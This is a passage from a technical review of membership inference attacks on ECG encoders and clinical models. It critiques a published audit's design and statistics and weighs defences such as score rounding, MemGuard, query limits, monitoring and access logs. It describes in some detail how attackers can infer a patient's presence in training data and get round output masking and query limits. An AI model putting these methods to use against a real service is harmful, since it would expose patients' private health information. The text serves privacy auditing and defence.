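- LTDB has only 7 recordings of 14 to 22 hours, which PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Long-Term ECG Database* (1999) attributes to a collaboration between MIT and the same hospital.
- MITDB has half-hour recordings of 47 people, also from Beth Israel, as Moody and Mark (2005) explain in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*.
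- SHAREE covers 139 patients with high blood pressure, whom Melillo, Izzo and colleagues, in *Smart Health for Assessing the Risk of Events via ECG (SHAREE database)*, recorded for about 24 hours each at a hospital in Naples.

Wang and colleagues describe LTDB as having recordings of 21 to 24 hours, with notes on reduced blood flow to the heart. That description fits a different collection, *The Long-Term ST Database (LTST DB)*, which has 86 such recordings from 80 people. But the audit's LTDB data total about 147 hours of ECG, which is right for 7 recordings and far too little for 86.

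Wang and colleagues converted every recording to 250 measurements a second, kept one lead, put the recordings on a common scale and cut them into ten-second windows starting every five seconds. They then trained four encoders on each dataset separately, twenty in all. Two of the four, SimCLR and TS2Vec, use contrastive training. SimCLR is a standard method from image recognition, and TS2Vec adapts the idea to signals by also comparing windows at coarser time scales. The other two are masked autoencoders, which hide half of each window in short pieces and learn to fill in the gaps. One is a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and the other is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the window.

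Wang and colleagues point out that organisations often train on nearly everyone in a dataset, which leaves nobody from the same source to serve as a non-member, so they took non-members from other datasets. Most doubts about the audit come from this choice.

### How the attacks work

Against a masked autoencoder, the attacker scores each window x by how well the model fills in the gaps:

g(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ MSEₖ(x),

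where MSEₖ(x) is the mean squared difference between the hidden parts of the window and the model's reconstruction of them under the k-th pattern of gaps. The attack uses eight fixed patterns, so K = 8. The minus sign gives better reconstructions higher scores.

Against a contrastive encoder f, the attacker uses a consistency score:

c(x) = (1/K) Σₖ cos(f(x′ₖ), f(x″ₖ)),

where x′ₖ and x″ₖ are two randomly altered copies of the window and cos is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. EncoderMI exploits the same signal in photographs. Wang and colleagues class this as a score-only attack, but the attacker needs either the embeddings themselves or a service that reports how similar two inputs are. A hospital that returned neither would block it.

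The attacker uses up to 2,000 windows per person and averages the 50 highest scores, on the theory that a few distinctive stretches of ECG reveal membership. A second version replaces this average with a small neural network that has 97 adjustable weights. The attacker trains it on people whose membership is already known, using the mean, standard deviation, maximum and 90th percentile of each person's window scores as inputs.

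An attacker with access to embeddings averages all of a person's window embeddings into one vector z, then measures how close it is to the vectors of known members:

score = −(1/5) Σᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over the five nearest known members. People close to known members get higher scores.

For every attack, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold on a calibration group, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%. They then measured the AUC and true positive rate on people outside that group.

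### When the score leaks more than the embedding

The table gives the AUC of the three attacks for SimCLR and for the convolutional masked autoencoder.

| Dataset and encoder | Score only | Learned classifier | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB, SimCLR | 0.912 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| BUTQDB, masked autoencoder | 0.944 | 0.722 | 0.750 |
| CHFDB, SimCLR | 0.580 | 0.620 | 1.000 |
| CHFDB, masked autoencoder | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
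| SHAREE, SimCLR | 0.637 | 0.647 | 0.690 |
| SHAREE, masked autoencoder | 0.490 | 0.667 | 0.580 |

The embedding attack on TS2Vec also had an AUC of 1.000 on BUTQDB and CHFDB. On SHAREE, AUCs for all four encoders and all three attacks lay between 0.49 and 0.69. At the strict threshold, the score-only attack detected no SHAREE members for three of the four encoders.

A hospital that returns only a score instead of embeddings can still leave the stronger attack open. For the masked autoencoder on BUTQDB, the attack using embeddings had an AUC of 0.750, while the attack using the score had an AUC of 0.944. This is probably because the model is trained to reduce its reconstruction error. A service that returns this error, perhaps to warn users about noisy recordings, gives the attacker a direct measure of how well the model fits each recording, whereas the embedding reflects that fit only indirectly.

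The embedding attack had a higher AUC than the score-only attack in all ten combinations of contrastive encoder and dataset, while for masked autoencoders the score-only attack had the higher AUC in eight of ten. The consistency across contrastive encoders is better evidence than any single pair of figures, although the ten comparisons reuse the same people. These results suggest that a hospital should choose which output to restrict based on how it trained the encoder.

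The learned classifier had a higher AUC than the plain score in nine of the twenty cases and a lower one in ten. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning helps when the evidence is spread across many windows and hurts when a single statistic already captures it. But a network with 97 weights, trained on data from a handful of people, could easily produce such mixed results by chance.

### How few people the figures rest on

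The TPRs show roughly how many members were in each test. In the embedding attacks on BUTQDB and CHFDB, every TPR is a multiple of 1/7, such as 0.571 (4/7) or 0.143 (1/7). The TPRs are multiples of 1/3 on LTDB, 1/23 on MITDB and 1/69 on SHAREE. These denominators are half of 15, 7, 47 and 139, rounded down, so half of each dataset's members appear to have been in the test. If so, "perfect detection" on BUTQDB means the attack found seven people out of seven.

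Wang and colleagues say they used equal numbers of members and non-members, which implies seven or eight non-members on BUTQDB. An AUC of 0.750 fits eight, since it would mean that the attack ranked the member higher in 42 of the 56 possible pairs. Eight people are far too few to measure an FPR of 1%. If the true FPR were 31%, the chance of no false alarms among eight non-members would be (1 − 0.31)⁸, or about 5%, so a test with no false alarms would only rule out FPRs above about 31% with 95% confidence. Ruling out an FPR above 1% with the same confidence would require 299 non-members and no false alarms.

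The audit does not report the FPR it measured. Advantage should be the TPR minus the measured FPR, but the audit's figures are the TPR minus exactly 0.01, apart from some that Wang and colleagues set to zero. With eight non-members, the measured FPR could only be 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on, so 0.01 must be the target FPR. If even one false alarm occurred, the real advantage was at least 11 percentage points lower than the paper reports.

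The perfect AUCs are very unlikely to be luck, because scores that carried no information would rank all seven members above all eight non-members only once in 6,435 tries. The masked autoencoder's AUC of 0.944 is much weaker evidence. It equals 17/18, and together with the TPR of 0.667 it fits a test with three members and six non-members. Random scores would do at least that well on such a test 2.4% of the time, and the audit reports 60 results, so one or two this good could be chance. The comparison with the embedding attack is also uncertain, because with seven members and eight non-members, an AUC of 0.750 has a standard error of about 0.13, and the true value could well be as high as 0.944.

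Other figures are hard to reconcile with each other:

- In the score-only attacks on BUTQDB, the TPRs for three of the encoders are 0.800, 0.333 and 0.143. No single group of 18 or fewer members could produce all three, so the number of people tested must have differed between encoders.
- The embedding attack uses the five nearest known members. If three of LTDB's seven people were in the test, at most four were left.
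- With three members and four non-members, the AUC can be 0.500 or 0.542 but nothing in between. The paper gives 0.510 and 0.520 for two of the LTDB encoders.
- The other four datasets contain only 84 people, which is too few to match SHAREE's 139 members one for one. The paper names no further source of non-members.

It is also unclear how the audit counted people. Nemcova and colleagues recorded one woman twice and one man three times, and the first three digits of each recording's name identify the person. Wang and colleagues group BUTQDB recordings by the part of the file name before the first underscore, which in PhysioNet's files includes the recording number. That rule would treat the two repeat participants as five people. The same man could then be both a known member and a test subject, and his nearest neighbour would be his earlier recording. The embedding figures are consistent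 with 15 people, so the software may group the recordings correctly despite the written rule.

The text has similar problems. It presents the embedding attacks as a main result, but elsewhere leaves a systematic evaluation of such attacks to future work, so Wang and colleagues may have added them late. It says a ten-second window contains 2,000 measurements, but at 250 a second it would contain 2,500. These slips are a reason not to rely on individual entries until someone has reproduced them, though they do not prove that any result is wrong.

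### Recognising the patient or the machine

Testing more people would not fix the problem with how the non-members were chosen. In each test, all the members come from one dataset and all the non-members come from others, so an attack can succeed by detecting where a recording came from, even if training left no trace of the person in the encoder.

The datasets differ in ways that a simple program could detect. Nemcova and colleagues recorded BUTQDB at 1,000 samples a second, and Melillo and colleagues recorded SHAREE at 128. A signal sampled 128 times a second cannot represent frequencies above 64 Hz, and converting it to 250 samples a second does not restore them. A BUTQDB recording converted to the same rate can still contain frequencies up to 125 Hz. If Wang and colleagues drew BUTQDB's non-members evenly from the people in the other four datasets, two thirds came from SHAREE. Measuring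 how much of the signal lies between 64 and 125 Hz might then be enough to tell most members from non-members. The recorders used for CHFDB captured little above about 40 Hz, and everyone in that dataset has severe heart failure, which often changes the ECG.

The recordings also differ in length. A MITDB recording yields about 417 windows on average, while the day-long recordings supply the full 2,000. If window scores follow a normal distribution, the top 50 scores out of 2,000 average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 50 out of 417 average 1.7. The score-only attack therefore favours people with long recordings, whether or not they are members. The embedding attack avoids this bias because it averages all the windows.

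Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design may confound membership with dataset characteristics, and that high attack performance does not imply "pure subject identification". Yet they say the mixed pool of non-members removes "trivial dataset-specific cues". Mixing makes the non-members more varied, but the members still share a source, and the attack can still use that source as a cue.

Their main defence is that recognising a contributing institution is itself a privacy risk. That is true if the institution's participation is secret and the encoder reveals it. But if a program can identify a Brno recording from its frequencies alone, the attacker learns nothing new from the encoder.

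Recognising the source of an ECG is also very different from recognising a participant. Suppose a hospital has recorded 100,000 patients on the same machines and trained an encoder on 1,000 of them. An attack that detects the machine flags all 100,000. It looks perfect when the non-members are patients from elsewhere, but among the hospital's own patients its FPR is 100%, and a flagged patient still has only a 1% chance of being a member. The attack would probably miss a member if the attacker's copy of the ECG came from a phone.

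The embedding attack is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because it measures how much a person resembles known members. Patients with the same disease and the same recorder may have similar embeddings even in an encoder trained on none of them. The CHFDB results for SimCLR suggest this. The distance to known members had an AUC of 1.000, while the consistency score, which tests for an effect of training without using known members, had an AUC of 0.580. If the encoder had strongly memorised these patients, the consistency score's AUC would probably have been higher.

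The SHAREE results give some reason to trust the audit, because they show that differences between datasets do not guarantee a successful attack. SHAREE's low sampling rate ought to make its recordings easy to recognise, yet the embedding attack's AUC never exceeded 0.69. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figures to SHAREE's larger and more diverse group of patients. Size is a plausible reason, because each person affects the encoder less in a larger group. Diversity is less convincing, since everyone in SHAREE was at least 55, had high blood pressure and attended the same clinic.

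Like the attacks that Sun and colleagues tested, the embedding attack requires the attacker to already know some members. An attacker who knows just five members of a 15-person cohort already knows a third of the participants.

### Attacks that never query the model

Researchers who test language models have the same problem. Developers rarely set aside a random part of their training data, so researchers collect non-members afterwards from similar sources. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight evaluation sets for text and image models. On all eight, simple programs that never queried a model did better than the best published attack.

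One set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. The best published attack detected 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. A program that checked whether the latest date on the page was before 2023 detected 52.3%, and one that used the words on the page detected 94.7%.

Careful matching did not solve the problem. LAION-MI is a set of captioned images in which the non-members' captions were translated into English and the images were filtered so that members and non-members looked alike on average. The best published attack detected 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, while Das and colleagues detected 8.9% using the captions alone. In another set, the two groups were research papers from February 2023 and from March 2023. Counting a few telling words still detected 2.7% of members, against 2.5% for the best attack.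 Converting all ECGs to 250 measurements a second is a similar attempt to make the groups comparable, and there is no reason to expect it to work better.

These evaluations cannot show whether the models keep their training data private, because an attack may be using the same clues as the simple programs.

Later work suggests that the problem is still common. *FiMMIA* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features of the inputs alone and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it tested. It found LAION-MI mostly unaffected, which seems to contradict Das and colleagues, but the two probably measured different things. *FiMMIA* used the AUC, which reflects the whole group, while Das and colleagues looked for the few members whose captions stood out.

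Other researchers have tried to build fairer tests. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for language models of four sizes, matches members to non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, so researchers can see how much of an attack's success comes from the mismatch.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines memorisation as the causal effect of including a record in training, which is the comparison made in the membership game. The most direct way to measure this effect is to train many models, as Knolle and colleagues did. Randomising which records go into a single training run takes less computation, but records trained together can affect each other's results. An evaluation that picks non-members afterwards, as Wang and colleagues' did, must also account for differences between members and non-members.

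A statistical correction may help when nobody can randomise. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) models how attack scores vary with the kind of record among the available non-members, then estimates what non-members would have scored if they had resembled the training data. This could work for hospitals whose patients and equipment overlap. It would be much less reliable for BUTQDB, where no non-member used the same recorder and the correction would have to extrapolate far beyond the scores it was based on.

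### Running the attack on a model that never saw the data

A useful check is to rerun the whole attack on a model that did not train on the supposed members. Anything the attack still detects must come from differences between the groups. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Their attack tries to tell whether a whole table was in the training data by combining up to 678 measurements of how the model responds to changes in the table, such as corrupting some of its answers.

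On a model called SAP-RPT-1-OSS, the attack had an AUC of 0.994. On the model that had seen none of the tables, the AUC was 0.689, so differences between the tables explained part of the result but far from all of it. On another model, TabDPT, the simplest version of the attack had an AUC of 0.675, slightly below the 0.686 on the model that had never seen the data. Two more complex versions did slightly better on TabDPT than on the model that had never seen the data, by 0.06 and 0.08. An AUC of 0.675 normally suggests a modest leak, so without this comparison an auditor could easily have attributed all of TabDPT's result to leakage.

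Wang and colleagues could do the same with encoders they already have. For example, they could repeat the attack on CHFDB using the SimCLR encoder trained on MITDB, leaving MITDB's patients out of the non-members. If the AUC stayed close to 1.000, the original result would reflect the patients' disease or the recorder. If it fell to about 0.5, the likely cause of the original result would be training on CHFDB's patients.

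### When the institution's participation is the secret

An attacker who wants to know whether a hospital contributed data can use dataset inference, which tests a whole collection of records at once. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, developed a version for encoders to help owners prove that someone had stolen their model. It works in three steps:

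1. The tester divides some of the owner's private training records into two parts and fits a statistical model to the encoder's embeddings of one part.
2. The tester measures how well that statistical model fits the embeddings of the other part, and how well it fits the embeddings of new records.
3. If the training records fit significantly better on average, the tester concludes that the encoder derives from the private data.

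For a well-trained encoder, the difference is small on any one record but becomes clear over many. A hospital's participation can therefore be much easier to detect than a patient's, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that institutions face a risk of their own. But Dziedzic and colleagues require the new records to come from the same distribution as the training records, and the ECG audit does not meet that condition for either institutions or patients.

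A model can even reveal a dataset without having seen its individual records. Wahdany and colleagues generated artificial tables that matched real tables in the distribution of values in each column and the correlations between columns. Models trained on the artificial tables still showed a detectable trace of the real ones. A hospital's encoder might likewise reflect its patients as a group while revealing little about whether any particular patient took part.

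### The experiment that would settle it

The question needs members and non-members who differ only in whether they were in the training data. A researcher could get them as follows:

1. Take ECGs from one hospital and toss a coin for each patient. All of a patient's recordings go to the same side.
2. Train the encoder on the patients who came up heads.
3. Use some of the remaining patients to set the threshold and the rest to measure the true FPR.
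4. Repeat with new coin tosses, so that each patient is a member in some runs and a non-member in others.
5. Run the same attacks on an encoder trained without any of these patients. The AUC should be about 0.5, and a higher figure would reveal a mistake in the design.

Knolle and colleagues' studies of medical classifiers used random halves in this way, and suitable ECG collections exist for doing the same with encoders. Their work on memorisation used 799,981 ECGs from 161,332 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and more than ten million from 1.8 million patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Half the patients in the smaller collection would provide about 80,000 non-members. If there were no false alarms, the researcher would need only about 3,000 to rule out an FPR above 0.1%.

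The researcher could use the same collections to test the claim that small cohorts leak most. They could draw 15 patients at random, train an encoder on them, attack it using other patients from the same hospital as non-members, and repeat this several hundred times. If the attack's AUC stayed close to 1, a small cohort would be enough to cause leakage. If it fell towards 0.5, the perfect scores on BUTQDB and CHFDB would probably have come from the recorders used and the patients' diseases.

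Adding patients from a second hospital would separate the two kinds of leak. A difference in scores between members and other patients of the same hospital would show that the encoder reveals participation. A difference between the first hospital's non-members and the second hospital's patients would show that the attack can distinguish the hospitals. To find out whether training caused that second difference, the researcher would again compare the result with one from an encoder trained on neither hospital's data.

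The large collections have only about five or six ten-second ECGs per patient, so they cannot show what an attacker gains from thousands of windows of one person's ECG. To measure this, Wang and colleagues could randomly split SHAREE's 139 patients into members and non-members, since all of them attended the same clinic and have recordings of about a day. With 69 non-members, the true FPR could be as high as 4.2% even if the attack produced no false alarms. The split would therefore be too imprecise for a strict test, but it would remove the differences between datasets and need no new data.

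## Limiting outputs, limiting queries and logging access

An organisation that has already trained its model may not be able to run that experiment before people start using the model. It can still control what the service returns, who can send queries and how many they can send, and what it logs about those queries. These controls do not change the model, so any trace of a patient left by training stays in the weights and only becomes harder to reach.

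### Rounding scores

Suppose an ECG model gives the target's recording a 0.79 probability of heart failure if it trained on that recording, and 0.76 if it did not. If the service rounds to the nearest tenth, it returns 0.8 in both cases, and sending the same ECG again gives the same result.

But the attacker can send many copies of the ECG, each with a little random noise. Say the noise makes the model's probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some copies now fall below 0.75 and come back as 0.7, and a few rise above 0.85 and come back as 0.9. The lower the mean of the unrounded probabilities, the more often 0.7 appears, so the mean of the rounded replies is very close to that mean. The model never trained on the noisy copies, so training affects its probabilities for them less. Suppose the mean is 0.77 if the patient is a member and 0.76 if not, a third of the original difference.

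The standard deviation is about 0.058 for a single rounded reply and about 0.006 for the mean of 100 replies. The AUC for this patient is 0.65 with 10 replies, 0.89 with 100 and almost 1 with 1,000. These figures assume that the attacker knows the two expected means from shadow models, and that nothing else affects those means. In reality, the means would also vary between training runs, and extra queries cannot average out that variation.

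Rounding works better when the model is very confident. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 are far apart on the logit scale that LiRA uses, but both round to 1.0 to one decimal place, and light noise is unlikely to push either below 0.95.

Rounding probabilities to the nearest tenth makes little difference to a doctor who sees 0.8 instead of 0.76. It could make the results much less useful to a clinic screening for a rare disease, because every probability below 0.05 would become zero. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would avoid most of that problem, but it would also leave 0.76 and 0.79 unchanged.

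### Hiding scores or adding noise

A service can also return only its highest few scores, return only the predicted label, or add noise to the scores. Hu and colleagues call these methods confidence score masking and say their main advantage is simplicity, since a provider can add them to a finished model. Returning the top three diagnoses out of ten gives little protection, because a simple attack needs only the highest score. Returning one diagnosis with no score hides more information, but users can no longer tell a borderline case from a clear one, and label-only attacks still work. *Sampling Attacks* (2020) introduced a label-only attack that uses repeated queries to make up for the missing scores.

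Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, designed noise specifically to mislead an attacker:

1. The provider trains its own classifier to tell members' scores from non-members'.
2. For each reply, the provider looks for a small change to the scores that would leave this classifier undecided, with an output of 0.5. The change must not alter the top diagnosis, and the scores must still be valid probabilities.
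3. The provider applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set budget.

The provider doesn't know which classifier an attacker will use, so MemGuard relies on different classifiers making similar mistakes. Users always get the same diagnosis as before, with somewhat distorted scores.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* tested a version of MemGuard that could change the scores without limit. The next table gives each attack's accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The correctness check predicts that a record is a member if the model classifies it correctly. The noise attack adds random noise to the record up to 10,000 times and counts how often the label stays correct.

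| Training data | Correctness check | Score attack, no defence | Score attack, MemGuard | Noise attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult census data | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The models were not private despite the 50% figures. MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so an attacker could still use the correctness check and reach 73.9% on the hospital records. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* recommends comparing score attacks with the correctness check as a general test. If a score attack does much worse, the defence is probably hiding the signal from that one attack.

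An attacker can beat MemGuard while still using the model's confidence scores. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), Song and Mittal argue that a fair test lets the attacker know the defence and train shadow models that use it too. With MemGuard defending a classifier trained on the Texas hospital records, the original attacks had a reported accuracy of 50.3%, but Song and Mittal's best simple attack reached 74.2%. On location records, the figure rose from 50.1% to 69.1%. Without MemGuard, the best attacks reached 79.4% and 81.1%, so the defence helped, but far less than its first evaluation suggested.

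### Defences and the most exposed records

These tests all report averages. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) looks at the records most at risk. It describes a mock defence that reveals one person's membership and protects everyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 records, an attacker's true positive rate across all records could exceed the false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the mock defence would pass a standard evaluation.

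Real models also leak more about some training examples than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended classifiers, trained on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images, to measure the true-positive rate for each image separately at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It was 99.9% for the most exposed image, compared with 4% for the whole dataset.

They then tested five defences, adapting the attack where necessary. One defence, HAMP, changes the training and also replaces the model's scores with random ones in the same order. LiRA detected only 2.1% of members through those scores. A label-only attack detected almost three times as many by sending 18 altered copies of each image and recording which ones the model classified correctly.

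Aerni and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels to imitate the most exposed records. On these images, membership inference had a TPR of roughly 30% to 70% against HAMP and two other defences, at the same FPR of 0.1%. A hospital's records will also contain some wrong diagnoses, and hiding the scores would do little to protect those patients. The exact rates may differ between photographs and ECGs.

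### Explanations

Some services return an explanation with each prediction. One common method, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near the input to show the user which features mattered. Another, the counterfactual explanation, gives a slightly altered input that would have received a different label.

Counterfactual and LIME explanations both tell an attacker roughly how far a record is from the point where the label changes, which label-only attacks otherwise need many queries to find. With a counterfactual, the attacker measures the distance between the original input and the altered one. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on this distance that needs one query per target, after 30 to 100 queries on records whose membership the attacker already knows. The attack uses only the label and the explanation, and its success rate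 reached 0.95 in the best case. The paper notes that an earlier study found no useful membership signal in LIME's explanations, so the LIME result needs repeating.

A provider can't always withhold explanations. Doctors may need them to spot a bad prediction, and Hamdache and colleagues point out that some American and European rules require reasons for certain automated decisions. A provider that hides its scores for privacy should also test whether its explanations leak membership.

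### Removing embeddings

If a service stops returning embeddings, attackers can no longer measure their lengths or their distances to other embeddings. Aerni and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much this helps. They trained a SimCLR encoder without labels, put a linear classifier on top, and attacked the combination at a false positive rate of 0.1%. LiRA detected 5.8% of members through the classifier's scores, and an attack adapted to the contrastive loss detected 7.1%. When the attacker could see the encoder's output, the adapted attack detected about three times as many members as LiRA had. On unusual images from another dataset, it detected up to 65%.

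Hiding the embeddings therefore removed much, but not all, of the leak in this test. It would help less with a masked autoencoder that returns its reconstruction error, because in the ECG audit that error often revealed more than the embedding did.

Users lose more from this control than from rounding. They can no longer search for patients with similar ECGs or train their own classifiers on the embeddings. A hospital could offer partial replacements by running the search itself, or by training classifiers for its users and returning only the predictions.

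### Returning only pooled results

A service for researchers might return only the average score of a group of patients. A single average hides each patient's score, but an attacker who can choose the groups can recover one patient's score from two averages. Suppose the average is 0.412 for 50 patients including the target and 0.404 for the other 49. The target's score is then 50 × 0.412 − 49 × 0.404 = 0.804.

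Pooling and rounding work better together than alone. If the service rounds both averages to two decimal places, the error in the target's score can reach almost 0.5, which makes the result useless. The attacker would have to repeat the subtraction with many different groups to average out the error. The provider can make this harder by refusing groups that differ by only one patient, though an attacker with two accounts could split the requests between them.

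Pooling must average across different people, because averaging across one patient's recordings is part of what a subject-level attacker would do. A doctor who needs a result for one patient can't use a group average, so this control suits research services but not clinical ones.

### How many queries attacks need

Query limits stop attacks that depend on many queries, but several strong attacks need only one. Two of the three attacks in Shokri and colleagues' original paper query the target model once per record, as does the standard form of LiRA. Label-only attacks used to need many more queries, but OSLO needs only one. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes another single-query attack, You Only Query Once, which sends a carefully altered copy of the record.

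In Hamdache and colleagues' LoMime attack, the attacker trains a copy of the target model with up to a million queries, then uses the copy to test any number of people for membership without querying the service again.

The table shows how long an attacker would need for one target if a service allowed each user 1,000 queries a day, a limit used only for illustration. The three label-only attacks in the lower rows come from *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*.

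| Attack | Queries to prepare | Queries per target | Time for one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models, using scores | None | 1 | Same day |
| OSLO | None | 1 | Same day |
| XposedMIA, using explanations | 30–100 | 1 | Same day |
| Label-only, random noise | None | Under 300 | Same day |
| Label-only, distance to label change | None | About 2,500 | 3 days |
| Label-only, combined | None | About 12,500 | 13 days |
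| LoMime | Up to 1,000,000 | None | Up to 1,000 days |

The limit would make LoMime impractical for a single user, but it would only delay the other attacks. Attacks that need few queries require other resources. Peng and colleagues' OSLO, for example, requires the attacker to train models in advance, which took 25,000 extra images in the tests on small photographs. An attacker without suitable ECGs or enough computing power might have to use attacks that need more queries, and the limit would then matter more.

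A query limit also slows anyone testing a whole population. At 1,000 queries a day, testing 100,000 people once each would take 100 days. But the limit does almost nothing to protect a patient whom someone has already singled out.

This limit is a particular problem for ECG services, because ordinary use can involve so many queries. Under it, analysing the 8,640 ten-second stretches in one day-long recording would take nine days, so the hospital would have to allow at least 8,640 queries a day. Wang and colleagues' score-only attack uses at most 2,000 stretches per person, so an attacker could then test four people a day. If the attacker had to request each of the attack's eight masking patterns separately, testing one person would take up to 16,000 queries, or about two days. Limiting the number of patients instead of queries would suit clinics better, but it would not stop an attack on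 one patient.

### Approving users

Query limits are easy to evade if anyone can open several accounts. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* rejects them as a defence for that reason, and estimates that a 2,500-query attack costs about 25 cents per record. The objection is strong for a public website but weaker for a hospital that checks each user's identity and employer. These checks make it harder to open false accounts, and query limits make a stolen account less useful.

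Approval also keeps out strangers and lets the hospital prohibit membership inference in its terms of use. The remaining risk comes from approved users and anyone who takes over their accounts. Approved users may also have the best access to a target's ECG, since a clinic that uses the service will have recordings of its own patients. Applying for approval takes legitimate users time, and small clinics or independent researchers may not qualify.

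### Whether attack queries look different

In the simplest attacks, the attacker sends one unaltered ECG and reads the score, as a doctor would. The service cannot see what the attacker then does with the score. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, notes that attackers who build shadow models through a prediction service send legitimate queries, so the provider treats them as ordinary customers.

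Attacks that send many altered copies are easier to notice. Searching for the smallest change that alters a label produces a long run of nearly identical inputs, often close to the point where the diagnosis switches. Hamdache and colleagues count avoiding this pattern as an advantage of their single-query attack. But nearly identical inputs are also common in normal use of an ECG service. Software may cut a recording into overlapping windows, and a technician may filter a noisy trace in several ways. An attacker could also spread the copies over weeks or mix them with ordinary requests.

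There is little published research on detecting membership queries. Hu and colleagues sort defences into score masking, regularisation (methods that limit overfitting), distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and differential privacy. None of these involves monitoring for suspicious queries. There seems to be no published test of how often a monitor would catch membership inference on a clinical service, or how many doctors it would wrongly flag.

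False alarms could overwhelm a hospital. Suppose users start 5,000 sessions a day and one session a month is an attack. A monitor that caught every attack and flagged only 0.1% of ordinary sessions would raise about 150 false alarms for each attack.

A hospital might instead watch for queries that exactly match its training records. A match could mean that someone has a stolen copy, though it could also come from a doctor treating that patient. The hospital would have to do this silently, because if the service blocked or delayed matching queries, an attacker would learn that the patient's record was in the training data.

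### What an access log can do

A log is most useful after someone already suspects an attack. Suppose a patient learns that an insurer somehow knew of their treatment at an addiction clinic. To find out whether anyone had tested the patient's ECG on the clinic's model, an investigator would need a log with:

- the person and organisation behind each query, not just a shared account;
- the time and the version of the model;
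- enough information about the input to recognise the patient's ECG;
- what the service returned, including any embeddings that the user exported.

The hardest part of logging is deciding what to store about each input. Keeping every ECG would create a second collection of patient data to protect. The service could instead store a hash, a short code calculated from the recording, but changing one measurement completely changes an ordinary hash, so the log would miss noisy copies. Storing an embedding would make altered copies easier to recognise, but the inversion attacks on ECG encoders showed that an embedding can reveal much of the original recording. A hospital could keep the inputs for a limited time, encrypt them and let only investigators read them.

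With a good log, the hospital can trace suspicious queries, suspend an account and tell the people affected. Users who know their names are attached to their queries may also be less willing to try an attack. That deterrent is weaker against someone who is using a stolen password or expects the queries to look normal.

Logging cannot undo an inference, because the attacker already knows the answer by the time an investigator reads the log and closes the account. Logs also don't cover work done elsewhere. If a partner has exported 50,000 embeddings for research, they can measure lengths and distances on their own computer, and the log shows only the export. LoMime would leave a record of heavy use, but not of which people the attacker later tested on the copied model.

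### The NIH standards as an example

NIH (2025) set rules for data repositories in *Required Security and Operational Standards for NIH Controlled-Access Data Repositories*, a notice published on 24 September 2025. The rules apply to repositories that NIH funds or runs, that store or provide research data over the long term, and that rely on federal employees to review each request for access.

NIH phased in the requirements. Repositories had to register immediately. From 1 November 2025, they had to document that they follow the relevant laws and policies, and use a standard process for granting access. Since 25 February 2026, they have also had to meet standards for data submission, security and public transparency. A repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can.

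The notice does not specify what a log must contain, and the detailed procedures are in a separate guidebook. NIH wrote the rules mainly to keep health data away from foreign adversaries and to make its repositories more consistent. They are a useful example of how to check who gets access to a dataset. But they would not normally apply to a hospital that offers ECG scores to other clinics, and a repository could follow them fully without examining what a trained model reveals.

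### Auditing patient by patient

A hospital can learn more by attacking its own model before release. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* treats the most realistic attacker as one who has a single deployed model and cannot train others, but the hospital can train as many shadow models as its computing resources allow.

Measuring each patient's risk at a strict threshold takes many models. To estimate one patient's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, the hospital would need well over 1,000 models trained without that patient, since 1,000 would produce only about one false positive. Knolle and colleagues' 200 models per dataset were enough to calculate each patient's AUC, but not to measure such a low FPR.

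Aerni and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They choose 500 test records that resemble the most exposed ones and train 64 models, including each test record in the training data of a random half of them. One guess per record per model gives 32,000 guesses, of which 16,000 are about non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means 16 guesses that wrongly label a non-member as a member. The method estimates how much privacy risk the most exposed patients might face without identifying those patients.

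The result depends heavily on the choice of test records. When Aerni and colleagues took the 500 most exposed images in CIFAR-10, the TPR was 63%, well below the 99.9% for the single worst image. Mislabelled images came close to the true worst case for ordinary classifiers, but would be a poor choice for an encoder trained without labels, because its training doesn't use the wrong labels. For an ECG encoder, a hospital should use unusual recordings instead.

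Whatever the audit finds, the hospital still has to act on it by retraining the model, returning less or keeping the model private.

### AI agents as auditors

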